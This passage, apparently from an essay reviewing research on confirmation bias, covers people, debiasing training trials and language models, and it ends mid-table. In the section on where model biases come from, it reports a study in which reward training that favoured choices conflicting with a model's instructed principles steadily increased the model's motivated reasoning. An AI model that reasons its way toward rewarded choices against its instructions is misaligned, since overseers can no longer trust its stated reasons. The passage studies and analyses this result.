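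Outside the laboratory task, pessimism about oneself isn't obviously realistic. In *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, participants estimated how likely others were to choose them as a teammate. People with more symptoms of depression started with lower estimates, but others did not choose them significantly less often.

### Autistic people and consistent choices

If a shopper prefers a USB drive with more storage to one that lasts longer, adding a third drive that nobody would want should not change her mind, but it often does. When the third drive has slightly less storage and a slightly shorter life than the longer-lasting one, it makes the longer-lasting one look good, and more people choose it. Marketers call such an option a decoy.

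In *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions* (2017), Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark showed ten pairs of products to 90 autistic adults and 212 others. Each pair appeared twice, with a decoy that favoured a different product each time. The autistic adults chose the same product both times more often than the others did, by 0.6 standard deviations.

The autistic group also did better on a test of cognitive ability, averaging 10.8 out of 16 against 7.3. After Farmer and colleagues adjusted for ability, age and gender, the autistic group's odds of choosing consistently were still about one and a half times as high. But the autistic participants came from a university's research register and the others from a market-research company. Farmer and colleagues excluded 3 per cent of the autistic group and 16 per cent of the other group for failing simple attention checks,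 so the groups may have differed in how much they cared about the task. A second comparison avoided this problem by recruiting everyone from the same website. People with many autistic traits were again more consistent than people with few, but the difference was about half as large.

*Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks* suggests this may be because autistic people are less concerned with how others will judge their choices. A product that clearly beats another is easy to defend to a spouse or a boss. If that is why decoys work, people who resist them might also have some difficulty anticipating other people's opinions, though Farmer and colleagues didn't test this.

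Autistic people also seem less prone to framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes what people choose. For example, people take more risks when the safe option is described as "losing 30 of your 50 pounds" than when it is described as "keeping 20". *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder* replicated the finding that this effect is smaller in autistic people. Among its participants without autism, those who were better at sensing their own bodily signals had larger framing effects. This is one of the few results that fit the prediction, since the less biased people were worse at something useful. It doesn't show that losing the bias would make anyone lose that ability.

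Some researchers went further and proposed that autistic people generally think more deliberately and less intuitively. In *Rethinking fast and slow processing in autism*, Taylor, Farmer and colleagues (2022) found that autistic traits did not predict either kind of thinking on cognitive tasks after allowing for age, sex and cognitive ability, although people with more of these traits described themselves as less intuitive. Brosnan and Ashwin disagree. In *Thinking, fast and slow on the autism spectrum*, they gave 74 autistic people and 132 others problems with a tempting wrong answer, and the autistic group gave more deliberative answers.

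An eye-tracking experiment in 2021 found that, as the options gained more features, autistic people decided faster than others, looked at less of the information and spent more of their time on the option they eventually chose. Searching this way is consistent but not even-handed, so it would be a mistake to infer from the decoy experiments that autistic people have less confirmation bias.

Everyday decisions can also be hard for autistic people. *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts* cites personal and clinical reports of mental "freezing" and exhaustion. Working everything out without shortcuts might cause both, but a noisy shop or an unpredictable colleague could also exhaust an autistic person.

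### Investors with brain injuries

In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Baba Shiv and colleagues studied 15 people with injuries to parts of the brain involved in emotion. They gave each person $20 and 20 chances to bet $1 on a coin toss. Bettors lost the dollar on heads and got $2.50 on tails. Each $1 bet therefore returned $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to bet every time.

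The injured people bet in 84 per cent of rounds and finished with an average of 25.70 dollars. Healthy people bet in 58 per cent and finished with 22.80. People with injuries elsewhere in the brain bet slightly more often than the healthy people but finished with 20.07.

Much of the 2.90 dollar gap in earnings was luck. Each bet gains 25 cents on average, so betting in 84 per cent of rounds instead of 58 should earn only about 1.30 dollars more. How often people bet is better evidence than what they earned. It shows that the injured people were less reluctant to risk a loss, which is different from giving fair weight to evidence against their beliefs.

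The game also favored them, because betting was always the right choice. If tails had returned 1.50, each bet would have lost 25 cents on average, and someone who bet regardless would have done worst. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues found a similar pattern in a card game played by patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one of the areas involved in emotion. Two decks paid 100 dollars a card but carried 1,250 in penalties for every ten cards, a net loss of 250. The other two paid 50 a card and carried 250 in penalties for every ten, a net gain of 250. Healthy people gradually moved to the second pair, while the patients kept returning to the first.

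Patients with this damage often still score normally on intelligence tests but make ruinous decisions about money, work and relationships. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem that a useful capacity can require a bias, because the injury does much more than reduce the fear of losses. It also weakens the emotional signals that warn people away from bad choices, and someone could keep those signals while learning to accept a good bet.

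### When several things change at once

Other differences between people with and without a bias can hide the harm of losing it or make that harm look larger than it is. Suppose that losing a bias lowers a person's score on a test of persistence by 5 points, and that people without the bias happen to sleep better, which adds 5. A researcher comparing the two groups would find no difference and might conclude that the bias was useless. If the people without the bias slept worse instead and lost another 5 points, she would find a 10-point gap and might attribute all of it to the missing bias. She could adjust for sleep if she had measured it, as Farmer and colleagues adjusted for ability, but she couldn't adjust for a difference she hadn't thought of.

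People can also learn to compensate for a disadvantage of having less bias, which makes the disadvantage harder to detect. Someone who has been unusually fair-minded since childhood has had decades to find other ways of persuading people or sticking with a difficult project. Even if that person now does both as well as anyone, the bias might still help people who have never had to manage without it.

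## Trials of training against bias

When an experimenter trains a randomly chosen half of a group, differences in how well people sleep don't matter much, because chance spreads the good sleepers across both halves. Trials like this can show whether people can learn to correct for a bias and what they lose by doing so, but researchers have put far more effort into measuring the benefits.

### Asking people to be fair

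The simplest form of training is an instruction. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions. Lord and Lepper, who had worked on the death-penalty experiment five years earlier, suspected that people are biased because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failing Francis Bacon had noticed centuries before.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people judged new evidence on a social issue, and in the other they tested an impression of someone's personality. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider the opposite, for example by checking whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the other conclusion. Asking for fairness did little, while considering the opposite reduced the bias in both experiments.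 Making the opposite possibility more obvious in the materials also helped, even without any instruction.

This makes sense if people already believe they are being fair, since the request then gives them nothing new to do. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes an experiment in which Taber and Lodge told participants to set their feelings aside and be objective about political arguments. The participants with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on arguments they disagreed with, but they used the time to attack them. They averaged six or more hostile thoughts about each of these arguments and about half a thought in its favour.

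Considering the opposite also reduces anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards the first number they consider. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed reasons why that number was wrong were less influenced by it.

However, all these people had the instruction to consider the opposite in front of them. Someone reading the news at home has to remember the technique and want to use it.

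### An hour with a detective game

After American intelligence analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, an official inquiry found that they had discounted contrary evidence. A US intelligence research agency later paid for training games meant to reduce such biases. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two of the games against instructional videos.

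In one game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tempt them into bias. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player sees how biased their decisions were and does practice problems. In a typical problem, a cook replaces three of the usual ingredients in a cake, including the sugar, which is replaced with honey, and the cake turns out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the player should bake the cake again with sugar and keep the other two replacements. Many people want to keep the honey instead. The game takes about an hour. The video takes half as long and explains the same biases, but gives no practice or feedback.

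Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to the game or the video and tested them before training, straight afterwards, and again 8 weeks later. A second experiment used a different game and video on three other biases, with the last test after 12 weeks. In all, 481 people completed the laboratory sessions and 388 the later tests. The table gives the average improvement on the first test, in standard deviations:

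| Bias | Game, at once | Game, 8 or 12 weeks later | Video, at once | Video, 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by character, not circumstances) | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
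| Projection (assuming others think and feel as oneself) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

The game reduced confirmation bias about as much as it did most of the others, but nearly half of that improvement had disappeared after 8 weeks. The effect on the blind spot hardly faded. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that, averaged over the first three biases, the game cut bias by about 46 per cent immediately and 35 per cent in the long term, compared with 19 and 20 per cent for the video.

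Knowing about a bias was not enough to avoid it. Morewedge and colleagues also tested how well people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, the group that watched a video and the group that played a game both began with about 35 points out of 100. The video group rose to 69 and the game group only to 59, yet the game group was less biased.

The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test before. One result makes this a real worry. The game taught three forms of confirmation bias, but the tests covered six. After 8 weeks, people had improved by 0.65 standard deviations on the forms the game hadn't taught and by only 0.24 on those it had. They may have learned a general lesson that applied to all six, but it would be odd for them to retain it best where nobody had taught it. (The difference wasn't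 reliable once the researchers allowed for people's starting scores.)

Comparing the game with the video avoids this problem, because both groups took the same tests. But the comparison doesn't show whether the game worked better because of its feedback or because it lasted twice as long.

### A test the students didn't recognise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that training would help outside the laboratory, where nothing reminds people to watch for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They offered the detective game to graduate students at a business school in Paris. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their courses, with a different teacher and no mention of the game. Some had played the game before they solved the case, and others had not.

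The case, based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, puts the student in charge of a motor-racing team that must decide whether to race on a cold day. Racing pays well unless the engine fails. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, with no clear pattern. Another shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Students have to compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

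Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 trained students. The training may have changed the decision of about one student in seven, but most trained students still got the answer wrong. The published article describes trained students as 29 per cent less likely to race, but the abstract on the journal's website now gives 19 per cent, which follows from the two percentages above.

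The students chose their own training dates, so this wasn't a randomised trial. More conscientious students might have signed up early, and the trained group scored slightly higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this and for grades. They also did a separate comparison of students who had played within three days before or after the case, who should have been more alike. Among these 94 students, 48 per cent of the trained and 73 per cent of the untrained chose to race.

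How long the effect lasts is less clear. Among the students who had trained more than six weeks before the case, 63 per cent chose to race, compared with 57 per cent of those who had trained recently. That difference could be due to chance. But the earlier group had only 57 students, and the difference between them and the untrained students could also be due to chance.

The students' written reasons suggest how the training worked. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They gave slightly more against it, 1.23 compared with 1.08, but that difference could easily be chance. If these reasons reflect how the students decided, training made them less inclined to argue for racing, the tempting option, but not much better at finding arguments against it. However, as Sellier and colleagues acknowledge, the students may have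 decided first and written their reasons afterwards.

### Forecasting real events

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested training on questions whose answers nobody knew yet, unlike the racing case, which has one right answer that a teacher chose in advance. The project's volunteers forecast world events in a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that a training module lasting less than an hour improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over the control group.

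The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If someone gives a 70 per cent chance to an event that then happens, the outcome counts as 1 and the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. A 10 per cent improvement brings it to 0.081, the score for a forecast of about 71.5 per cent. This is a small gain on any one question, but the forecasters answered many.

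The result is good evidence that brief training can make people more accurate. But the module taught several things besides resisting confirmation bias, such as starting from how often similar events have happened before, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reducing confirmation bias.

### How well the results hold up

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for trials that tested people at least two weeks after training or in a realistic setting unlike the training, and found only 12. All 12 tested whether the effects lasted, and in most of them training games still had an effect at the later test. Only one tested whether training changed behaviour in a different setting, and it found some sign of this. They concluded that there was insufficient evidence that such training substantially helps people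 make better decisions in real life.

Several of these trials suggest that confirmation bias takes more practice to correct than other biases do. Clegg and colleagues found that a professionally made video reduced the fundamental attribution error and the bias blind spot after 8 weeks but had no effect on confirmation bias. A game reduced all three. Playing it a second time improved the lasting effect on confirmation bias but not on the other two. In one of Dunbar and colleagues' experiments, longer and repeated play helped with confirmation bias but not with the fundamental attribution error.

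A newer, larger review is not much more encouraging. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. On average, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained student would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57 per cent of the time. Every trial either had clear weaknesses in its methods or gave too little information to rule them out, and some trials that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

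*Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland press release about this research, said that training can reverse erroneous thinking, which is a generous description of a small average effect. But two of the researchers wrote in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* that confirmation bias had proved "almost impossible to budge through education". Students could understand the bias and still look for information that supported their views. Games worked better than lectures, and overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback.

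This is hard to reconcile with the large effect of the detective game. The difference may be partly because the game's effect was measured against people's own earlier scores, whereas the review compared trained students with control groups. The review also covered only randomised trials, which excludes the racing case. But the game may simply be better than most of what teachers have tried. A large randomised trial with an untrained group and a delayed, disguised test of confirmation bias would help to settle this.

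Ordinary teaching may also help. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports a field experiment in which critical thinking classes reduced bias.

### Seeing bias in other people

People who don't think they are biased have little reason to use what they learned, so the detective game also targets the bias blind spot. People tend to judge others' bias by how they act, but look for their own by introspection. They find none because they can't observe the process that produced their belief, so the belief just seems true.

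Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, studied the blind spot in people whose mistakes could have very serious consequences. They recruited more than half of one European country's national risk analysts, who estimate the chances of disasters such as floods and pandemics, and compared them with master's students. Everyone heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked through the motor-racing case, this time as a lesson rather than a test.

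After training, confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups. The trial had no untrained group, and the second test came straight after the lesson, so it adds little to the earlier trials' evidence on lasting change. But it shows that experienced professionals have room to improve.

Both analysts and students rated themselves as less biased than average before and after the training. The size of this blind spot was unrelated to how much confirmation bias a person showed, and people whose blind spot shrank during the session were no more likely than others to become less biased. The detective game's lasting effect on the blind spot is therefore less valuable than it looks, because people can learn to admit to a bias without becoming any less biased.

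The measure is also flawed because it counts anyone who claims to be less biased than average as having a blind spot, including people who are less biased than average. The analysts, for example, did show less confirmation bias than the students. We can be sure that many people are wrong only when nearly everyone makes the claim, and even then we can't tell which ones.

### What the correction costs

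The main worry about training is that people will overcorrect. Someone who has learned to distrust their first idea may distrust it even when it is right, or give up a useful rule of thumb. The researchers who ran the racing experiment reply in PsyPost that trained students made better decisions, so the training helped more than it harmed.

But withdrawing was always the right answer in their case, so training that merely made students more cautious would have improved the results just as much. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that the students' confidence didn't explain the effect, but a person can become more cautious without reporting less confidence. A better check would be to give half the students a version in which the graphs show that racing is safe. If trained students withdrew from that race too, they would have overcorrected.

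The forecasting tournament is a fairer test, because some of the events happened and others didn't. A forecaster who overcorrected by moving every forecast towards 50 per cent would get a worse Brier score on the questions she had been judging well. The trained forecasters' scores improved overall, so they lost less accuracy to any overcorrection than they gained elsewhere.

Considering the opposite can also lead to overcorrection. Someone who asks whether they would have accepted the same study with the opposite result, and then forces the two answers to match, removes the bias but also loses the extra suspicion that Bayes' rule allows towards surprising results. This is probably a good trade for most people on most political questions, but it would be a bad one for a physicist reading about a perpetual-motion machine.

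Training against fake news, a related field, can make people more distrustful of true and false news alike. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of games that teach people how misinformation works. When the true and false items were comparable, the games made players more likely to call both kinds false but no better at telling them apart. If players had been tested only on false headlines, this would have looked like an improvement. Trials of training against confirmation bias could mislead in the same way if doubt were the right response to every test problem.

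Loss of confidence is the only possible drawback that Sellier and colleagues measured directly. Trained students were less confident in their decision by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale from 50 to 100 per cent, or roughly 4 percentage points. As a group they were still overconfident, because only 41 per cent of them chose the better option and the lowest confidence they could report was 50 per cent.

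The training might have made the students less persuasive. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments, people who were more confident for no good reason were more convincing. A trained student who is less sure of her choice and has fewer arguments for it might lose a debate to an untrained student who is wrong. Sellier and colleagues didn't have the students argue with each other, so we don't know whether the training had this effect.

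These trials also didn't measure whether trained people took longer over later decisions. The trained students wrote about as much as the others to justify their choice, which suggests their reasoning hadn't become much more laborious, but this is weak evidence about speed. An extra minute per decision could matter a great deal to a nurse who makes a hundred small judgements in a shift, though it would hardly matter in a business case.

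Correcting a false belief can do harm, even without overcorrection, when the belief protects people. Morewedge and colleagues mention some evidence that smokers overestimate the risks of smoking. Telling them the true risk might lead some to smoke more. But a smoker who weighed the true risk properly might not need to overestimate it.

Another approach is to change how a choice is presented. Reviews such as the one by Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti treat this separately from training. For example, over 10,000 miles, going from 16 to 20 miles per gallon saves 125 gallons of fuel and going from 34 to 50 saves 94, but many people think the second change saves more. People judged the savings better when researchers gave them the same figures as gallons per 100 miles. Similarly, a racing team that plotted its failures and successes on one graph would need less protection from confirmation bias.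 This approach requires almost no effort from the decision-maker, but it works only where somebody else has foreseen the mistake.

### Fast and slow feedback

If Byrnes is right that people learn to correct for their wishes where mistakes have quick consequences, experts who soon find out that they were wrong should be less biased than those who don't. Weather forecasters, the standard example, find out the next day whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler found that their forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when they give a 70 per cent chance. But Wagenaar and Keren found that weather forecasters were overconfident when they answered general knowledge questions, so their skill at judging rain had not carried over.

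At the other end are parole decisions, hiring and psychological testing, where Morewedge and colleagues cite research showing that highly trained professionals are less accurate than very simple mathematical models. A parole board may wait years to learn that it released the wrong prisoner, and it never learns that it wrongly kept one in. Like a simulated learner that sees only the results of the machine it plays, the board gets no evidence about the option it rejected.

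These comparisons fit the prediction but don't test it very well. They measure calibration and accuracy, which can suffer for reasons other than confirmation bias. Tomorrow's rain may also be easier to predict than a prisoner's next five years, so a parole board might do worse than a weather forecaster even if it were fair-minded. A better test would give people the same forecasting task, randomly vary how soon they saw the results, and measure how they treated evidence against their forecasts.

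The national risk analysts are hard to explain on Byrnes's view. Their country assesses its risks every five years, and they may never learn whether a forecast about a nuclear accident was right. Yet they showed less confirmation bias than the students, both on general problems and on questions about national risks. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had expected the analysts to have an advantage only within their expertise. Years of work experience didn't predict people's scores, so the job may not have taught the analysts to be less biased. The government might have chosen people who were already careful.

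### Habits or a changed tendency

Training could reduce a bias by weakening its cause or by adding a habit that offsets it. The results so far fit an added habit better. People learn most habits through practice and feedback, and these also reduce bias more than understanding the bias does. Much of what people learn about confirmation bias fades within two months unless they practise again. Even after training, the trained analysts, who were the least biased group in their experiment, gave a biased answer to about a third of the questions or more.

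But the habit isn't limited to the exercises that taught it. The game contained no racing cars or graphs of engine failures, and the case included no instruction to apply what students had learned. This counts against Kahneman's view that people correct themselves only when something reminds them to. The setting may still have been a subtle reminder, though, because business students expect to analyse a case study. The same student might not get such a reminder in an argument with her brother about immigration.

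Experimenters could test whether the underlying tendency remains after training by hurrying people or giving them a second task at the same time. If trained people are holding the bias back with effort, it should return under these conditions. If it did not return, the result would be harder to interpret, because training could have removed the bias or made correcting for it a habit that takes little thought, like an experienced driver's habit of checking the mirror.

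## Confirmation bias in language models and attempts to reduce it

Experimenters can switch off a language model's reasoning, or retrain a copy and compare it with the original, which they can't do with a person. Language models can also help explain where confirmation bias comes from, because they didn't evolve to persuade a tribe. But they learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they could have learned the bias from it, as Herd expected.

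### A network that had read nothing

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. They first had Claude v1.3, an early model from Anthropic, choose between slot machines in imaginary casinos. The prompt listed the results so far, so the model could learn from them without further training.

When Claude saw only the results of the machines it played, its choices fitted a learning rate of 0.87 for better-than-expected results and 0.10 for worse ones. When the prompt also gave the result of the machine Claude hadn't played, Claude learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins. Palminteri and colleagues found the same confirmation bias in people. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt attributed the results to somebody else's play.

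Claude might have been imitating people, so Schubert and colleagues also trained small neural networks from scratch only on slot machine problems, with their winnings as the reward. The networks' choices showed the same patterns, and the networks won more than either Claude or people did. This result matters more than Claude's because the networks had no human text to imitate and nobody to persuade, so any bias they had must have come from learning to choose well.

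Schubert and colleagues conclude that uneven updating is rational in these tasks, which would make it a bias worth keeping. But the networks may instead have learned quickly at first and more slowly later. Networks trained this way should come close to the best possible Bayesian learner, and Godara showed that an unbiased Bayesian learner appears to have a confirmation bias when researchers fit constant learning rates to its choices. Schubert and colleagues fit constant rates, and they acknowledge that some other process could have produced the pattern.

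Even if the uneven rates are real, the training rewarded good choices rather than accurate estimates, so a network could overrate the better machine without losing any reward. Schubert and colleagues leave open whether the same bias would appear in tasks where it does harm.

### Guessing hidden rules

In the 2-4-6 task, the learner also has to decide which evidence to look for. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words because language models have probably seen the original puzzle during training. In one game, the model is given a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and the hidden rule is "animals". "Vertebrates" also fits, and a model that guesses this will get a "yes" for every vertebrate it tries. To find its mistake, it has to try an invertebrate such as a beetle.

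Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75 per cent of its games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68 per cent. Both belong to the newer type of model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The best model without this training, DeepSeek-V3.1, managed 41 per cent. Reasoning was not enough on its own, since GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, found the rule in only 12 per cent. (Stronger models than any of these have since appeared.)

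The models that relied most on positive tests did worst. Positive tests made up 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for the models without reasoning training. Bertolazzi and colleagues estimate that the odds of success in a game with only positive tests are 0.016 times those in a game with none. By that estimate, raising the share of positive tests from 30 to 70 per cent would lower a 60 per cent chance of success to about 22 per cent.

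Bertolazzi and colleagues call the share of positive tests "confirmation bias", although they accept Klayman and Ha's point that a positive test is often the better one. They designed the games so that a natural first guess would be too narrow, and found that for almost every model, the current guess was too narrow in more than half of the tests. But a model that always used negative tests would also do well in these games, and would do badly in games where its guesses were too broad. So GPT-5.2-Chat's low confirmation bias score may come from good judgement about when to use negative tests, or from a habit of using them that happened to suit the task.

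Some failures had little to do with bias, because a player can readily give up a guess and still not think of the right one. In 92 per cent of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as that they all began with the same letter.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the numbers but used new rules, such as "all odd" or "the middle number is the largest". They tested eleven models, counting each Qwen3 model twice, with reasoning on and with it off. All eleven tried more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that broke it, and models that tried more sets that broke their guess tended to find more rules.

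However, switching on reasoning did not make the models more likely to try sets that did not fit their guesses. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B tried one such set for every two that fitted. With reasoning on, it tried one for every seven, yet it found 41 per cent of the rules instead of 33. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses.

### Keeping an answer after the facts change

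A model may also fail to change its answer when it is given contrary evidence it didn't ask for. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested this with puzzles about invented things, so the models couldn't rely on memorised facts. Suppose Atools are normally bright and Kitylu is an Atool. The model should answer that Kitylu is bright, then change its answer if it learns that Kitylu is an exception.

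Sadhu and colleagues took the cases in which a model had answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a fact that overturned the conclusion. The table gives the difference in percentage points for several of the nine models. "Default" puzzles are about general rules with exceptions. In "inheritance" puzzles, a category's properties also apply to its subcategories unless something blocks them.

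| Model | Default | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 18 |

GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5 per cent of the default facts that should have changed its answer. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B did almost as well with these facts as with supporting ones, but GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still had a large gap between the two.

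These gaps may exaggerate the bias. The right answer was "yes" after every supporting fact and never after an overturning one, so a model that always answered "yes" or repeated its last answer would have a gap of 100 points without weighing any evidence. That failure would be closer to the habit of repeating choices than to confirmation bias.

Another result suggests that the models weren't explaining away evidence against their conclusions. After each new fact in the default puzzles, Sadhu and colleagues asked whether it strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weakened" for 95 per cent of the facts that overturned the conclusion, but changed its conclusion for only 20 per cent of them. It seems to have judged the evidence fairly but failed to use it, whereas the people in the death-penalty experiment found fault with the studies they disliked.

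The order of the questions also mattered. One of the Gemma-4 models had no gap in the default puzzles when it gave its conclusion first, but a gap of 26 points when it first had to judge the effect of the new fact. A single test with a single wording can therefore make a biased model look unbiased.

### Reasoning in defence of a first guess

Step-by-step reasoning gives a model a chance to correct a wrong first guess, but the model may instead use the steps to justify it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025) studied this in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using three small models (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B). They measured how strongly each model favoured each answer to a multiple-choice question before any reasoning, then had it reason and answer again.

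Wan and colleagues analysed Mistral-7B's answers to common-sense questions in most detail. When the model strongly favoured an answer at the start, its reasoning was shorter, concentrated on that answer, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. It was also more likely to keep that answer, even when the answer was wrong. Reasoning slightly lowered its accuracy on these questions, from 71 to 69 per cent. On mathematical questions, reasoning helped all three models, and OLMo2-7B's accuracy rose from 24 to 53 per cent. A calculation can plainly contradict the first guess, whereas it is easy to find some argument for most answers to a common-sense question.

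A strong preference is often right, so keeping it isn't necessarily a bias. A model might also give the same wrong answer twice because it has learned something false, and fair reasoning wouldn't fix that. But neither point explains why the model gave fewer reasons against the alternatives.

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at much greater length. These models often continue after reaching an answer, apparently to check it. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined this checking in eight models working on mathematics and found that it rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, mostly in less than 2 per cent of cases. This figure is limited by how often the first answer was wrong. If 95 of 100 first answers are right, checking can't correct more than five. It would be more useful to know what proportion of the wrong answers the models corrected. *First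 Try Matters* also found that the models did more of this checking on easy problems than on hard ones, where mistakes are more likely.

Researchers can measure this kind of entrenchment without knowing the right answers. A reasoner that follows Bayes' rule can expect its probabilities to change, but not to rise or fall on average. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred claims a probability of 70 per cent, then thinks about them and ends with an average of 80 per cent. If this happens every time, the rise is predictable, and the model should have started at 80.

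*Martingale Score* (2025) uses this principle to test whether a model's starting probability predicts how reasoning will change it. If high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the reasoning is entrenching the model's initial view. The researchers found this pattern in GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models, on forecasting questions, online debates and reviews of scientific papers. The pattern remained when they prompted the models to think critically.

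Where the true answers were available, as in forecasting, more entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. This counts against the idea that the bias helped the models, at least on these tasks. But reducing the bias might not have improved the forecasts, because something else, such as poor knowledge of a subject, could have caused both the entrenchment and the mistakes.

### Human text or reward?

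Developers first pretrain a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, often instructions paired with good responses. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out which stage a model's biases come from.

Researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual examples and, separately, on the other's. They repeated each combination three times, because chance affects training, and then measured 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same examples, which suggests that pretraining influenced the biases more than fine-tuning did. On a measure of how clearly the models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and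 grouping by fine-tuning examples scored 0.03. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

This fits Herd's expectation that models would pick up biases from human writing. But 0.10 indicates weak grouping, and the two original models differ in size and design as well as in training data. The study also compares whole patterns of biases, so it provides little evidence about confirmation bias in particular.

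Fine-tuning also mattered. One of the 32 biases was a form of belief bias, in which prior knowledge affects judgements of whether an argument is valid. T5 and OLMo showed almost none of it before their usual fine-tuning, scoring −0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues think pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out.

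Reinforcement training of a model's reasoning is the stage of training closest to Byrnes's account of the brain. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that motivated reasoning increased steadily when this training rewarded choices that conflicted with the principles in the models' instructions.

This partly supports Byrnes, because reward can evidently teach a model with no body, feelings or social life to reason towards a rewarded conclusion. It also gives some support to Alexander's suspicion that self-serving reasoning comes easily to any brain that learns from reward. However, Byrnes's claim is about beliefs, and a model that makes excuses for a choice might still answer factual questions about that choice as accurately as before. To show that reward had distorted the model's beliefs, researchers would have to find that the model had also become worse at predicting the consequences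 of its choices.

The effect should also depend on what developers reward. A model rewarded only for correct answers in mathematics gets no reward for arguing for a wrong one. In this experiment, the reward conflicted with the models' instructions, which gave them an incentive to rationalise. The result therefore shows a risk of badly chosen rewards more than of reinforcement learning in general.

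### What reducing the bias does to a model

If confirmation bias were part of what makes a mind capable, reducing it in a model should make the model worse at something. Jhaveri and colleagues tried to reduce it with two techniques from experiments on people. In "Think-in-Opposites", the model takes one property of the last set of numbers it tried and tests a set with the opposite property. If it has just tried three rising numbers, it might try three falling ones. In the other technique, the model looks for two rules instead of one, which helped people a lot in the DAX and MED experiment.

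The table shows the effect of Think-in-Opposites on the six models that reasoned before answering. A token is a word or part of a word, so the number of tokens roughly measures how long a model takes.

| Model | Rules found, before | Rules found, after | Tokens per turn, before | Tokens per turn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 1,088 | 1,716 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 1,179 | 1,332 |
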